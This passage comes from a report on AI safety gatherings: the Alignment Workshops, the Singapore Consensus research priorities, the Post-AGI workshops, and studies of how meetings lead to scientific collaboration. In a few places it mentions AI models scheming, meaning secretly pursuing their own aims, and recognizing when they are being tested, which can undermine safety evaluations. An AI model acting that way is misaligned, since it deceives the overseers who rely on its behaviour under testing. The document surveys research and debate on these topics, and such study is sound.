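The unconference on Monday, the day after the Vienna workshop, was more ambitious. Tan counts 18 lightning talks and five sessions on various topics for nearly 100 people. That makes 23 places on the program, the same number as at the workshop, which had 11 invited speakers and 12 lightning talks. Relative to attendance, the unconference therefore gave people only a slightly better chance of presenting. The main difference was presumably that they could put themselves forward, whereas FAR.AI and its committee had chosen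 the workshop's program.

Tan doesn't say whether people without a place at the workshop could join the unconference. If most of the 100 had been at the workshop, Monday was mainly a chance to continue Sunday's conversations. That would still be useful, because a guest who had an idea during a Sunday talk could lead a discussion of it the next morning, while the speaker was probably still in Vienna. But it would have helped newcomers less than an event open to everyone at ICML.

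### What a newcomer gains from each

Parties are the easiest of these events to attend but probably the hardest to benefit from. A newcomer in a room of 500 has to work out who is worth talking to, interrupt a conversation and explain an interest in a few minutes over the noise. One of the 12 socials at ICML 2026 addressed the general problem by having attendees practice networking. People who already know a few researchers can ask for introductions, so they may get more from an open party than the newcomers it is meant to welcome. The panel at the Agents Safety Panel social helped in a simple way by giving strangers something to discuss afterwards.

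In a led discussion, newcomers don't need a reason to join the conversation, because the subject is on the schedule and a good moderator will bring in people who have been quiet. They can also ask basic questions, as the 2016 session at OpenAI showed. The group needs to be fairly small, though, since ten people in a 30-minute discussion like those in New Orleans would have three minutes each.

Newcomers can also lead a session, which makes them easier to find. A graduate student who offers a discussion on, say, how to test whether a model is lying will attract the people at the event who care most about that question. At a party, the student might talk to 20 people without meeting anyone that interested in it. The risk of leading a session is that nobody comes, or that a more confident expert takes over.

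The main workshop offers more time and a higher concentration of experts than the 2022 unconference or the ML Safety Social. It runs for two full days with over 200 people, many of them senior and expecting to be approached. Lim, the newcomer at the London workshop, gained most from her conversations there. The unconference and the social offered conversations too, and both used the same app for booking them.

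How much a newcomer gains also depends on how far along they are. Lim already had a research project and could ask precise questions about it. Someone who has only just heard of alignment would have less use for an expert's comments and might learn more from an evening of basic questions. Tucker seems to have been at an earlier stage when he went to the 2018 unconference, since he had not yet decided on graduate school, and meeting people who worked on safety helped him decide. There seems to be no similar public account from anyone who entered the field through one of the parties, although people are also less likely to write about the influence of a chance conversation at a party.

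## Meetings called for a single question or a joint statement

Some organizers have used a conference week for a single task, such as agreeing on a list of research priorities. During ICLR week in April 2025, Singapore hosted one such meeting and a broader workshop three days apart. At the Singapore Conference on AI, more than 100 people helped to revise a document that its organizers published as "The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities". FAR.AI's Alignment Workshop covered topics from interpretability to governance, and its guests didn't have to produce anything together.

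### The Singapore Conference on AI

The conference took place on 26 April, the third day of ICLR, but was not part of ICLR's program. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singapore government agency responsible for digital technology and media, organized it. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) explained that ICLR was bringing some 8,500 participants to Singapore, so it "made sense" to hold a week of other AI events around it.

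The organizers planned for "50 of the best global minds", according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety*. More than 100 people from 11 countries came. The announcement doesn't mention applications, and the organizers have not explained how they chose the guests.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) names the meeting's guests, listing just over 100 individual contributors with their employers. Eleven worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. Others came from government safety institutes, including those of Britain, Japan and South Korea, and from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI also attended.

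A planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, prepared the first draft. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks, chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments. They also used research agendas from AI companies, government bodies and academics. All participants received the draft, and the writers revised it several times in response to written comments and in-person discussion. The finished text came out on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting.

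The guests probably influenced the details of the finished document more than its structure. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025), which the organizers last updated two days before the meeting, lists three main sessions, on developing safe systems, assessing risk and controlling AI. The finished document has the same three parts. Participants had an hour for breakout groups on particular topics.

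### What the participants agreed on

In the document, risk assessment means working out how likely and how serious a harm is. For example, an "uplift study" compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without help from an AI system. Development covers deciding what a system should do, building it to do that, and checking that it does. Control covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when something goes wrong. In the 2025 edition, control also included research on helping society adapt to AI.

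Some methods could fit more than one category. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is a form of control if "the system" means only the language model, but adding it is part of development if the system includes the filter.

Song and colleagues also looked for subjects on which competitors have reason to cooperate. They compare AI companies with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because a crash hurts both. An AI company that finds a dangerous capability in its model might want to warn its rivals, but it would have to be careful about sharing how it brought out the capability, since others could use the same method to cause harm.

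Participants did not have to agree on how dangerous AI is. The document reports that some experts find it implausible that people will lose control of advanced AI, while others think it likely. Both groups can support research on measuring the risk. The document also leaves out research on AI policy, where agreement would probably have been harder.

Taking part committed the guests to very little. They gave their views "in their individual capacities", so the two OpenAI employees on the list did not commit OpenAI to adopting or funding anything. Being listed as a contributor is also weaker evidence of agreement than signing an agreed text, since a contributor might have argued unsuccessfully against a paragraph.

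IMDA held a second meeting in May 2026 to update the document. No flagship conference was taking place in Singapore at the time, but the meeting fell in the same week as ATxSummit, a technology event there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports participants from 13 countries. The committee grew from eight members to 14, with additions from IMDA and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

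The new edition makes societal resilience a fourth research area, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. It also gives more attention to models that recognize when someone is testing them. The 2025 edition described AI's ability to undermine human control as growing but still too limited to cause a loss of control. A year later, the new edition called such abilities "a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

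A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and letting a person interrupt it. Bengio and colleagues describe the main text as "not a policy document", but a government official could easily read it as policy advice because they sort the research priorities by policy area and call for stronger incentives for developers to follow good safety practices.

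### The Post-AGI workshops

The Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop was held to discuss a question, not to write a joint text. It took place in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, which was ICML's tutorial day according to AIhub's *What's on the programme at #ICML2025?* (2025). David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto organized it with Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit. People asked to attend through the workshop's own expression-of-interest form, linked from *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*. The university's Schwartz Reisman Institute called the guests a "highly curated mix" of researchers and policy experts in *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

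The organizers held a successor workshop in San Diego on 3 December 2025, during NeurIPS. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* describes it as "free but invite-only", invites applications and says guests don't need to register for NeurIPS. It was therefore off the conference program, as the Vancouver workshop appears to have been.

The organizers wanted to know which good social arrangements, if any, would be equilibria once AI could do everything people can, meaning that they would last because nobody able to change them had a good enough reason to. For the San Diego meeting, they set aside the main subject of the Alignment Workshops by assuming that developers would succeed in making advanced AI controllable or aligned, and asked whether people would still do badly.

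Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, gave one reason to think they might, based on work with Allan Dafoe. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) records the argument. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies. Over time, competition favors the institutions that help societies win, even if people live worse under them. A new technology can change which institutions those are, so a seemingly harmless invention can end up lowering welfare.

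If machines did nearly all the work and fighting, a government that once paid for schools and hospitals partly because it needed skilled workers and healthy soldiers could spend the money on more machines instead. A neighboring country that kept its schools and hospitals might fall behind, even if its voters wanted to keep them.

Schaeffer, who was in the audience, couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong". The premises sound obvious, but the conclusion depends on how intense the competition is. Countries with very different levels of welfare exist side by side today, which suggests that competitive pressure is often weak or slow. MacInnes's argument requires that this pressure become much stronger, or that AI remove the economic benefits of looking after people.

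The next speaker, Liam Patell of the research organization GovAI, argued against MacInnes directly. Using game theory, he found that if only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare. This is a good reply to the claim that competition must always erode welfare. It is less reassuring about the future, because there may be more than two competitors and states may not reach the good equilibrium. In his keynote, Joe Carlsmith discussed coordination, the classic solution to destructive competition, in which the parties foresee the damage and make credible commitments to avoid it. He was unsure how likely they would be to succeed.

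Duvenaud wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path on which AI would respect human interests, and that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones. He also worried that the workshop would make experts look as if they were "calmly handling the situation", when he had hoped it would show how little anyone had worked out.

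Outsiders can watch recordings of the talks, most of which are under ten minutes long. Having one question seems to have helped the discussion, because MacInnes and Patell could disagree about a specific claim in front of people who had come to hear about it. That would be harder to arrange among lightning talks on a dozen subjects.

The third workshop, in May 2026, moved to Berkeley and ran for two days without a flagship conference nearby. Like the Singapore meeting, the series began beside a conference and then no longer needed one. The subject also reached the official program in April 2026, when ICLR hosted the *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*. A different group, Crisostomi, Santilli and colleagues, organized it to discuss what research would still be worth doing after AGI.

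### Government institutes and a poll in Seoul

The directors of the international network of government AI safety institutes also met in Vancouver during ICML 2025, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. For discussion there, the network published a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content. It also released results from joint tests of AI agents, with Singapore leading on data leaks and fraud and Britain on cybersecurity.

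The network met again in San Diego alongside NeurIPS that December. It dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, 2025). Its members are nine countries and the European Union.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the members agreed on and five questions that remained open. For instance, they agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it and should consider how a system performs in different languages. Attendees could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. These results are modest, but readers can see where agreement stopped. The members also had clearer authority to speak for others,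 since each represented a government or the EU.

At ICML 2026 in Seoul, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute held what they called an "ICML satellite workshop" on how AI could strengthen democracy. Roughly 50 people came on 5 July, the day before the Alignment Workshop. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* reports that 57 participants ended the day by voting on 33 statements. They agreed most widely that current AI tools for cooperation would mostly fail under real political incentives.

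A poll is a better way to find disagreement than asking everyone to comment on a draft, because people can reject a statement without persuading its writers. But the published account gives only the total number of votes, 1,165, and not how they split on each statement. Participants each voted on about 20 statements, so even the most popular statement may not have had a vote from everyone.

Duvenaud also spoke in Seoul, where someone from the Cooperative AI Foundation challenged his pessimism about competition. The questioner said that Thomas Malthus had predicted that population would outgrow the food supply, but synthetic fertilizer proved him wrong, and asked why this time should be different. Duvenaud put the chance of things going well at about one in five. The workshop's organizers published the exchange but not his answer to the point about Malthus.

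### Can an invited group speak for a field?

In *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025), Tegmark said that an international summit in Paris, two months before the Singapore meeting, had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He thought the Singapore government had shown that people do agree.

The guests were neither elected nor a random sample of researchers, and they made up a little over 1% of the people at ICLR that week. Machine learning researchers who think safety work is a distraction had little reason to come, and the organizers had little reason to invite them. The eight people who prepared the draft came from five institutions: Mila in Montreal, MIT, Tsinghua, the University of California, Berkeley, and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark were already among the best-known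 people warning about catastrophic risks from AI.

The process also made agreement more likely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus", and a group with that aim will tend to soften or drop whatever people dispute. The document describes rounds of comments but no vote, and it does not explain what the writers did with objections they rejected.

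The 2025 edition also had no contributors who listed an employer in Africa or India, and Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country with institutions on the list. IMDA representatives acknowledged in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that Southeast Asia had governance concerns beyond the document's research priorities. The 2026 contributors included an official from India's technology ministry, which helps a little. But choosing experts more widely wouldn't address Teo's point at the opening that citizens will live with AI "without much say over who shapes its trajectory".

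The best reply to these objections is that the organizers published the text and the names, so anyone can check their work. A reader can count the institutions on the committee, as above. A reader can also see that Joshua Engels, whose work the writers cite for an MIT plan they call promising, is one of the contributors. The plan is to measure how reliably weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. His involvement is not improper, but it is useful to know about. Readers can also find mistakes, such as the wrong numbers for the research areas in the passage about the biological weapons filter, which several rounds of expert comments did not correct. Outsiders cannot check an off-the-record discussion at an Alignment Workshop in this way.

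Outsiders will find it harder to dispute the text than to check it. The organizers call it a "living document" and welcome comments. Before the second edition, three organizations held a workshop in Singapore to discuss what was missing from the first, and 38 people signed up. Registration required the hosts' approval but no prior knowledge of the document (Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*). People from all three hosts had attended the 2025 meeting. Bengio and colleagues credit the 2026 revisions to comments from participants in that year's conference and don't mention the discussion workshop. Outsiders can publish criticism, but they can't tell whether the writers will consider it.

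The document is good evidence that about 100 specialists, some from rival companies and countries, could work from the same list of technical problems. That is valuable when American and Chinese institutions cooperate on little else in AI. The document can't show what most machine learning researchers, or even most safety researchers, think. A survey of a random sample would show that much better.

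The claim also became exaggerated as it spread. Davies reported that "leaders from 11 countries" had attended, while the document mentions only participants, who spoke for themselves. Many more people probably read the headline about a "global consensus" than opened the document.

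## What studies of scientific meetings show

Lim left the London workshop with a possible collaborator, but one newcomer's experience can't show how often that happens. Researchers have studied the question in medicine, biology and political science, mostly by counting the papers or grant applications that people produce together after a meeting. The main difficulty is that attendees may already be looking for partners and might have found the same ones anyway, so the best studies compare people who met with people who by chance did not.

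Conferences are not the usual way to find a collaborator. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) cites a 2015 survey of collaborators who worked in different places, which found that one in six had met at a conference.

### Random rooms at Harvard

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment built into a grant competition at Harvard Medical School. In early 2012, 402 people each attended one of three identical evenings about medical imaging. Every team that wanted a grant had to send at least one member. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four rooms, which held 28 to 43 people. For 45 minutes, half the people in a room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they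 swapped.

Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details. People in different rooms therefore had the same written information about each other as people who shared a room, but much less chance to talk.

Applications were due about five weeks later. Among pairs who had come on the same night, 0.28% of those in the same room applied together, compared with 0.16% of those in different rooms, an increase of 75%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 112%, because only 19 same-room pairs applied together. About 11 of them would probably have done so anyway, so sharing a room led to roughly eight extra pairs.

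The effect was concentrated among people who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology. Sharing a room raised the chance that two of them would apply together from 0.35% to 0.94%. Boudreau and colleagues found no clear effect on other pairs. Sharing a room also did not lead to better applications, judging by the reviewers' scores.

Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, gave the same scientists electronic badges that recorded when two people stood face to face, then followed their publications for six years. About a quarter of the badges failed, which left 306 people and 15,817 pairs. On average, pairs who had shared a room published no more papers together than pairs who had not.

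The average may combine opposite effects for different pairs. Among pairs whose fields partly overlapped, Lane and colleagues estimate that talking led to 1.2 more joint papers, but the interval runs from 0.2 fewer to 2.6 more, and the group had only about 300 pairs. Pairs from the same field wrote roughly one fewer joint paper if they talked, and cited each other less. Lane and colleagues think researchers in the same field may come to see each other as competitors. They also suggest that people rushing to meet a grant deadline prefer partners from a familiar field, which would explain why same-field pairs had been the most likely to apply together.

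The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The average pair wrote only 0.03 papers together, so a single conversation is unlikely to have added or removed a whole paper. For same-field pairs who talked, the model predicts minus 2.2 citations, which is impossible. A simpler comparison of pairs who shared a room with pairs who didn't gives about 0.2 more papers for partly overlapping pairs and 0.13 fewer for same-field pairs.

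Lane and colleagues also found signs that people took up the evening's subject, imaging. Imaging journals made up 21% of the journals in which same-room pairs published together, compared with 6% for other pairs. An Alignment Workshop tries to get machine learning researchers to take up alignment, so this measure is closer to its aim than a count of joint papers.

### A conference that never met

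In August 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used the published program to identify who would have attended, and compared their later co-authorship with that of participants in the association's three previous meetings. It used a similar political science conference in the Midwest, which went ahead every year, as a control for other changes over time. The data cover 17,467 academics.

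Across all the meetings, 15.6% of participants later wrote a paper with someone else on the program, not counting co-authors of the paper they had presented. The cancellation reduced this by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. Campos and colleagues calculate that it prevented 76 pairs from forming among the 4,203 people on the program. The loss was clearest among people at different institutions and those with papers on the same broad theme. Being in the same session made no detectable difference.

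People who missed the meeting did not publish noticeably less. They seem to have found other co-authors, many of them closer to their existing circle. When people from the cancelled program published together, their papers appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on a list of 149. Campos and colleagues conclude that conferences mainly help people find better co-authors outside their usual group.

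The benefit to AI safety therefore depends on whom a new co-author replaces. If a machine learning researcher writes a paper with an alignment specialist instead of a colleague at their own institution, the field gains even if the researcher's total output stays the same. It gains much less if two alignment specialists swap co-authors.

Meetings can also spread ideas among people who never work together. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, Leon and McQuillin (2016) used the same hurricane and found that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within two years by five percentage points. In a study described in iSchools' *Knowledge Diffusion at Academic Conferences*, attendees cited work about 50% more often if their schedule had left them free to hear the talk. People without a place at an Alignment Workshop can get some of this benefit from the recorded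 talks.

### Gordon Research Conferences

The Gordon Research Conferences, a long-running series in the natural sciences, are the closest parallel to the Alignment Workshop. Each usually brings 80 to 150 people to a remote site for a week to discuss one topic. Scientists apply with an abstract, and an organizing committee chooses who attends. Everyone attends the same talks, and the afternoons include informal activities. A place costs about $1,000, including meals and a dormitory room.

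Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, used attendance lists from 15 Gordon conferences in biology from 1992 to 1995 to compare 1,254 attendees with 2,016 researchers who did not attend but had similar topics, experience and publication records. Attending increased joint work with other attendees by 9.4% among people who had never written a paper with anyone there, and by 19.5% among those who had.

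Many people had no joint papers with other attendees, so Chai and Freeman added one to each yearly count before calculating these percentage changes. For people without earlier ties, 9.4% therefore means very roughly one extra joint paper a year for every ten attendees. As in political science, people's overall level of collaboration did not clearly change.

Matching people on their publications can't show who was already looking for a collaborator. Chai and Freeman tried to correct for this by predicting attendance from a scientist's career stage, distance from the venue and similarity to the typical attendee. They then estimated the effect of predicted rather than actual attendance. Without this adjustment, going to a conference appeared to increase collaboration more than tenfold among people with no earlier ties.

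The drop from more than tenfold to 9.4% suggests that selection can badly distort a simple comparison. But the adjustment is also open to doubt, because it assumes that factors such as career stage affect these collaborations only by changing who attends. A senior scientist may need fewer new co-authors with or without a conference. Chai and Freeman accept that they may not have removed all the effects of selection.

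Junior scientists at the conference were 64% more likely than senior ones to form collaborations with other attendees. People who had already worked with several other attendees also formed many more new collaborations, so a small, selective meeting may both help newcomers and strengthen an existing circle.

### Small groups and repeated contact

Zajdela and Landry studied four Scialog conferences, three-day meetings of fewer than 70 scientists each, mostly early in their careers. The organizers use an algorithm to assign people to discussion groups. At the end, participants form teams of two to four and apply for funding. Of all the possible groups of three people, 52 became teams and 113,908 did not.

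Time together in the same small group was the strongest predictor of whether people would form a team. Zajdela and Landry measure this time by dividing the length of a session by the number of people in the group, so half an hour in a group of three counts as ten minutes. Ten more of these minutes with all three people together was associated with a 22-fold increase in their odds of forming a team. When only two of the three had met, the increase was 2.4-fold. Both increases are from a low base, since fewer than one in 2,000 possible trios became a team.

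Zajdela and Landry say these results are not causal evidence, but they cite earlier research on pairs at the same conferences that supports a causal link. By their measure, a half-hour private meeting counts as 15 minutes, while an hour in a group of 20 counts as three minutes. This difference is a reason to protect time for private meetings at a workshop, though the study covered only groups of three.

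How organizers arrange contact between participants may matter more than whether it happens in person. An earlier study by Zajdela found that conference design had the same effect in person and online, according to Northwestern University (2022). But Scialog puts everyone into groups, whereas most people who registered for the 2024 online AI safety unconference never joined a session.

Contact can also have lasting effects. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* (Tham, 2018) is a study of scientists who reviewed grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. Those who served on a panel together cited each other more for up to ten years, and the effect grew with the number of times they had met. This gives the host of a series of meetings a good reason to invite people back, although each returning guest leaves one less place for a newcomer.

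### How many people a guest can meet

A guest at the London or Harvard event would have left without speaking to most of the people there. Lim's three or four arranged meetings a day in London add up to six to eight people over two days, or 3 to 4% of the roughly 200 others there, though unplanned conversations made the real share higher. At Harvard, the badges recorded about 8% of possible pairs talking for at least a minute during the evening.

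When guests have time for only a few meetings, choosing whom to invite matters more than inviting more people. Suppose 10 of the 200 people at an event could help with a guest's project, and the guest meets seven people at random. The chance of meeting at least one of the ten is about 30%. Doubling the event to 400 people, 20 of whom could help, leaves the chance at about 30% because the guest still meets only seven people. If 20 people at a 200-person event could help, the chance rises to just over 50%.

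Instead of meeting at random, guests can use the event app to request meetings with the ten people most useful to them. A good list of attendees can therefore partly replace the selection of guests, provided those people accept. A larger event also helps guests with unusual interests. Someone whose subject attracts one researcher in 200 would probably find two at an event of 400.

### Meeting people and choosing them

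Most of these studies keep the guest list fixed and measure the effect of meeting. The Harvard organizers turned away only 36 of 471 applicants, because their ideas fell outside the competition, and divided the rest at random. The hurricane kept apart people who were already on the program, and the Scialog study compared groups within one selected crowd. None of these designs can show whether selected guests collaborate more than people at an open meeting. The Gordon conferences are selective, but Chai and Freeman's estimate does not separate any benefit of choosing the guests from the effect of spending a week together.

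The Harvard results give some indirect support for choosing guests, because the effect of meeting depended on who met. The Alignment Workshop's mix of alignment specialists and other machine learning experts looks like the partial overlap that seemed to produce more papers, though the group with partial overlap had the least data. An open event could create the same mix by assigning people to small groups, as Scialog does.

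The two studies that rely most on chance suggest similar rates of new pairs. The Harvard evenings produced about eight extra pairs from 402 people, and the cancelled conference would have produced about 76 from 4,203. That is roughly one extra pair for every 50 to 55 participants, although one study counted grant applications and the other counted papers. At that rate, a workshop of 200 would create about four extra pairs.

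This is only a rough guide. Alignment Workshop guests can have two days together and arrange private meetings, which could raise the number, but they have no shared grant deadline that would give them a reason to form teams. Many also work for competing companies. Chai and Freeman expect people in industry to exchange less information than academics, and note that someone more senior may have to approve a formal collaboration.

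FAR.AI could learn more by studying its own applicants. Chai and Freeman wanted to compare scientists who attended a Gordon conference with others who were accepted but didn't go, but the organizers' privacy concerns prevented it. FAR.AI already knows whom it accepts and rejects, so it could fill 20 places by lottery from applicants it considers equally suitable, then compare the later work of those who got in and those who didn't. That would show how getting a place affects an applicant's later work. To learn whether selection itself helps, FAR.AI would have to run two similar workshops, choosing the guests for one and drawing them at random from the applicants for the other.

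## Whether the events widened the community

FAR.AI has not announced any experiment testing whether these events widened the AI safety community, so the evidence is indirect. "Widened" can also mean several things. The events might have brought in more people, including first-time attendees. They might have drawn people from more countries and kinds of employer, or people who disagree more with the organizers and each other. Guests might also have gone on to work with researchers outside AI safety.

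Attendance is the easiest of these measures to check, and it has more than doubled since the first workshop. But a workshop can grow by inviting more people from the same circle, so the other measures matter more.

### New and returning speakers

No full guest list for any Alignment Workshop seems to be public, so outsiders can't count the first-time guests. The nearest substitute is the list of speakers FAR.AI names on its event pages and in its write-ups. But speakers are not typical guests, since organizers pick them for what they have to say, and in London they made up less than a fifth of attendees.

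The table shows how many people FAR.AI names as speakers, panelists or moderators, and how many of them it had also named at an earlier workshop.

| Workshop | Named speakers | Had spoken before | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco 2023 | 7 | – | – |
| New Orleans 2023 | 37 | At least 2 | – |
| Vienna 2024 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Santa Cruz 2024 | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| Singapore 2025 | 30 | 7 | 23% |
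| San Diego 2025 | 37 | 14 | 38% |
| London 2026 | 36 | 10 | 28% |
| Seoul 2026 | 28 | 12 | 43% |

Some of the lists are incomplete. FAR.AI's page for the *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* lists the seven main speakers but omits people who gave only lightning talks. At least two of the people it omits, Been Kim and Boaz Barak, are on the list for the *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*. The Singapore workshop had over 40 presentations, but *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* lists only 30 people.

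The eight lists contain 174 different people, of whom 137 (79%) appear only once. Every workshop since New Orleans has had at least 16 speakers who were not on any earlier list. A small core of speakers also returns regularly. Stephen Casper, who studies how to attack and test AI models, has spoken at all seven workshops since San Francisco. Adam Gleave has spoken at six and Gillian Hadfield, who works on regulation, at five.

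Returning speakers had a larger share of the program in Seoul than in Vienna. Some increase was likely, because the Vienna organizers had 44 earlier speakers to invite back and the Seoul organizers had 158, so the larger share doesn't necessarily mean that the series is becoming less open to new speakers.

Someone giving a first talk at the workshop also isn't necessarily new to the field. Stuart Russell first appears on the Vienna list, eight years after he founded a center for AI safety research at Berkeley. Other first-time speakers seem to have come from neighboring subjects. In San Diego, for example, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech explained why language models make things up, and Kamalika Chaudhuri of Meta spoke about privacy. The lists are good evidence that the organizers kept finding new speakers, but weaker evidence that those speakers were new to AI safety.

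### Employers and countries

FAR.AI lists an employer for almost every speaker at the three latest workshops, but not at the earlier ones. The next table puts each person under the first employer listed.

| Type of employer | San Diego 2025 | London 2026 | Seoul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and academic institutes | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Companies | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Nonprofits and independent research groups | 7 | 9 | 11 |
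| Government bodies | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Not given | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No sector dominates the speaker lists. Academics were the largest group in San Diego and London, and nonprofits were the largest in Seoul, where three of the 11 nonprofit speakers worked for FAR.AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supplied nine speakers in San Diego. The three companies also supplied nine in London, all from Google DeepMind, but only one in Seoul, Noam Brown of OpenAI.

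Speakers are harder to count by country because companies and many nonprofits have staff in several. Universities are easier to place, and American ones employed 13 of the 16 academic speakers in San Diego, half of those in London and four of the nine in Seoul.

Seoul also had the most speakers from East Asian organizations. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* describes talks by Jiayu Shen of Alibaba, Changyi Li of Fudan University and Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University, and a panel with Myuhng-Joo Kim of South Korea's AI safety institute. San Diego had one such speaker, from Peking University, and London had none. Both members of the Seoul program committee also worked at East Asian universities, KAIST in South Korea and Fudan in China.

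This is progress, though four of 28 speakers is a modest share for a workshop in East Asia. Kim is the only speaker FAR.AI identifies with a Korean employer, so local researchers had little part in the published program. Singapore may have done better, but FAR.AI lists too few speakers' employers to make a count possible. Nobody on the three latest lists has an employer in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

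### Disagreement on the program

The organizers have given critics of safety research some of the longer talks. In London, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute challenged research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, he compared it with 1970s research on ape language and thought its methods might be circular. Marius Hobbhahn, whose organization studies scheming, gave a main talk at the same workshop. He wanted researchers to find out which training conditions make scheming more likely.

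In a lightning talk in London, Zhijing Jin of the Max Planck Institute listed the field's blind spots, including democratic values and social and political harms. She thought universities were well placed to do the independent work needed on these subjects. In Singapore, Mark Brakel described the tactics big AI companies use to resist regulation, on the same day that two OpenAI employees spoke.

People also disagreed about methods. In Santa Cruz, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticized formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Max Tegmark spoke in favor of "provably safe AI" in New Orleans and again in San Diego.

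All these speakers seem to accept that advanced AI could be very dangerous. Many researchers in AI ethics, which studies harms such as bias and unfair treatment, have a more basic objection. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls it the "distraction argument": focusing on unlikely future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from harms that AI already does, often to marginalized people. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender are two of its best-known proponents, and neither is on any of the eight lists. They may have declined invitations, but either way guests didn't hear the argument from the people who make it most forcefully.

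Putting opponents on the same program doesn't guarantee a debate. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a venue but talk past each other, as on panels where each side states its priorities and nobody asks the hard questions. FAR.AI's write-up of the London event summarizes Summerfield's and Hobbhahn's talks separately and doesn't record any exchange between them, though they may have debated off the record.

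### Testimonials and outcomes

FAR.AI has published no attendee survey or follow-up study of the Alignment Workshops. Its *Events* page has five testimonials. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind calls the workshop "my go-to event in alignment", and Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin says it was the most productive academic event he had attended "per unit of time".

The other three are from Yoshua Bengio, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and James Fox. All except Fox have spoken at an Alignment Workshop. Fox works for Schmidt Sciences, one of FAR.AI's main funders. Dragan and Knox have also served on program committees. None of the five is a student or describes coming into the field through a workshop.

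The testimonials show that some busy, senior people value the workshop highly, but not what those people would have done without it. Dragan already directed safety research at a large AI company and could have met many of the other guests elsewhere.

There is little evidence for FAR.AI's broader claims. In the "Our Impact" section of the same page, FAR.AI says that the events bring experts together, advance research and inform policy, but gives no figures. Tan wrote that the New Orleans workshop "brought AI alignment into the mainstream" and mentioned positive feedback, but did not report how many guests gave it or what they said. The workshop took place a year after the release of ChatGPT, which had surely done far more to make alignment a mainstream subject. In the newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment*, FAR.AI says that the San Diego program "deepened shared understanding" of the risks,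 but does not explain how it knows this.

FAR.AI may well survey its guests privately. Horizon Omega published its survey results after the 2024 online unconference, including the unflattering ones.

*Past Events* records one concrete product of a FAR.AI meeting, though not of an Alignment Workshop. The meeting, held in Berkeley in April 2024, brought together scientists working on quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems, and they produced a joint position paper. FAR.AI says they had "independently converged" on similar ideas before they met. The meeting therefore helped people who already agreed to write together, which is useful but doesn't bring in outsiders.

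### Who writes papers with whom

Nobody seems to have studied whether guests at these events later worked with researchers outside AI safety. On a related question, Roytburg and Miller studied how often people who write about AI safety co-author papers with people who write about AI ethics.

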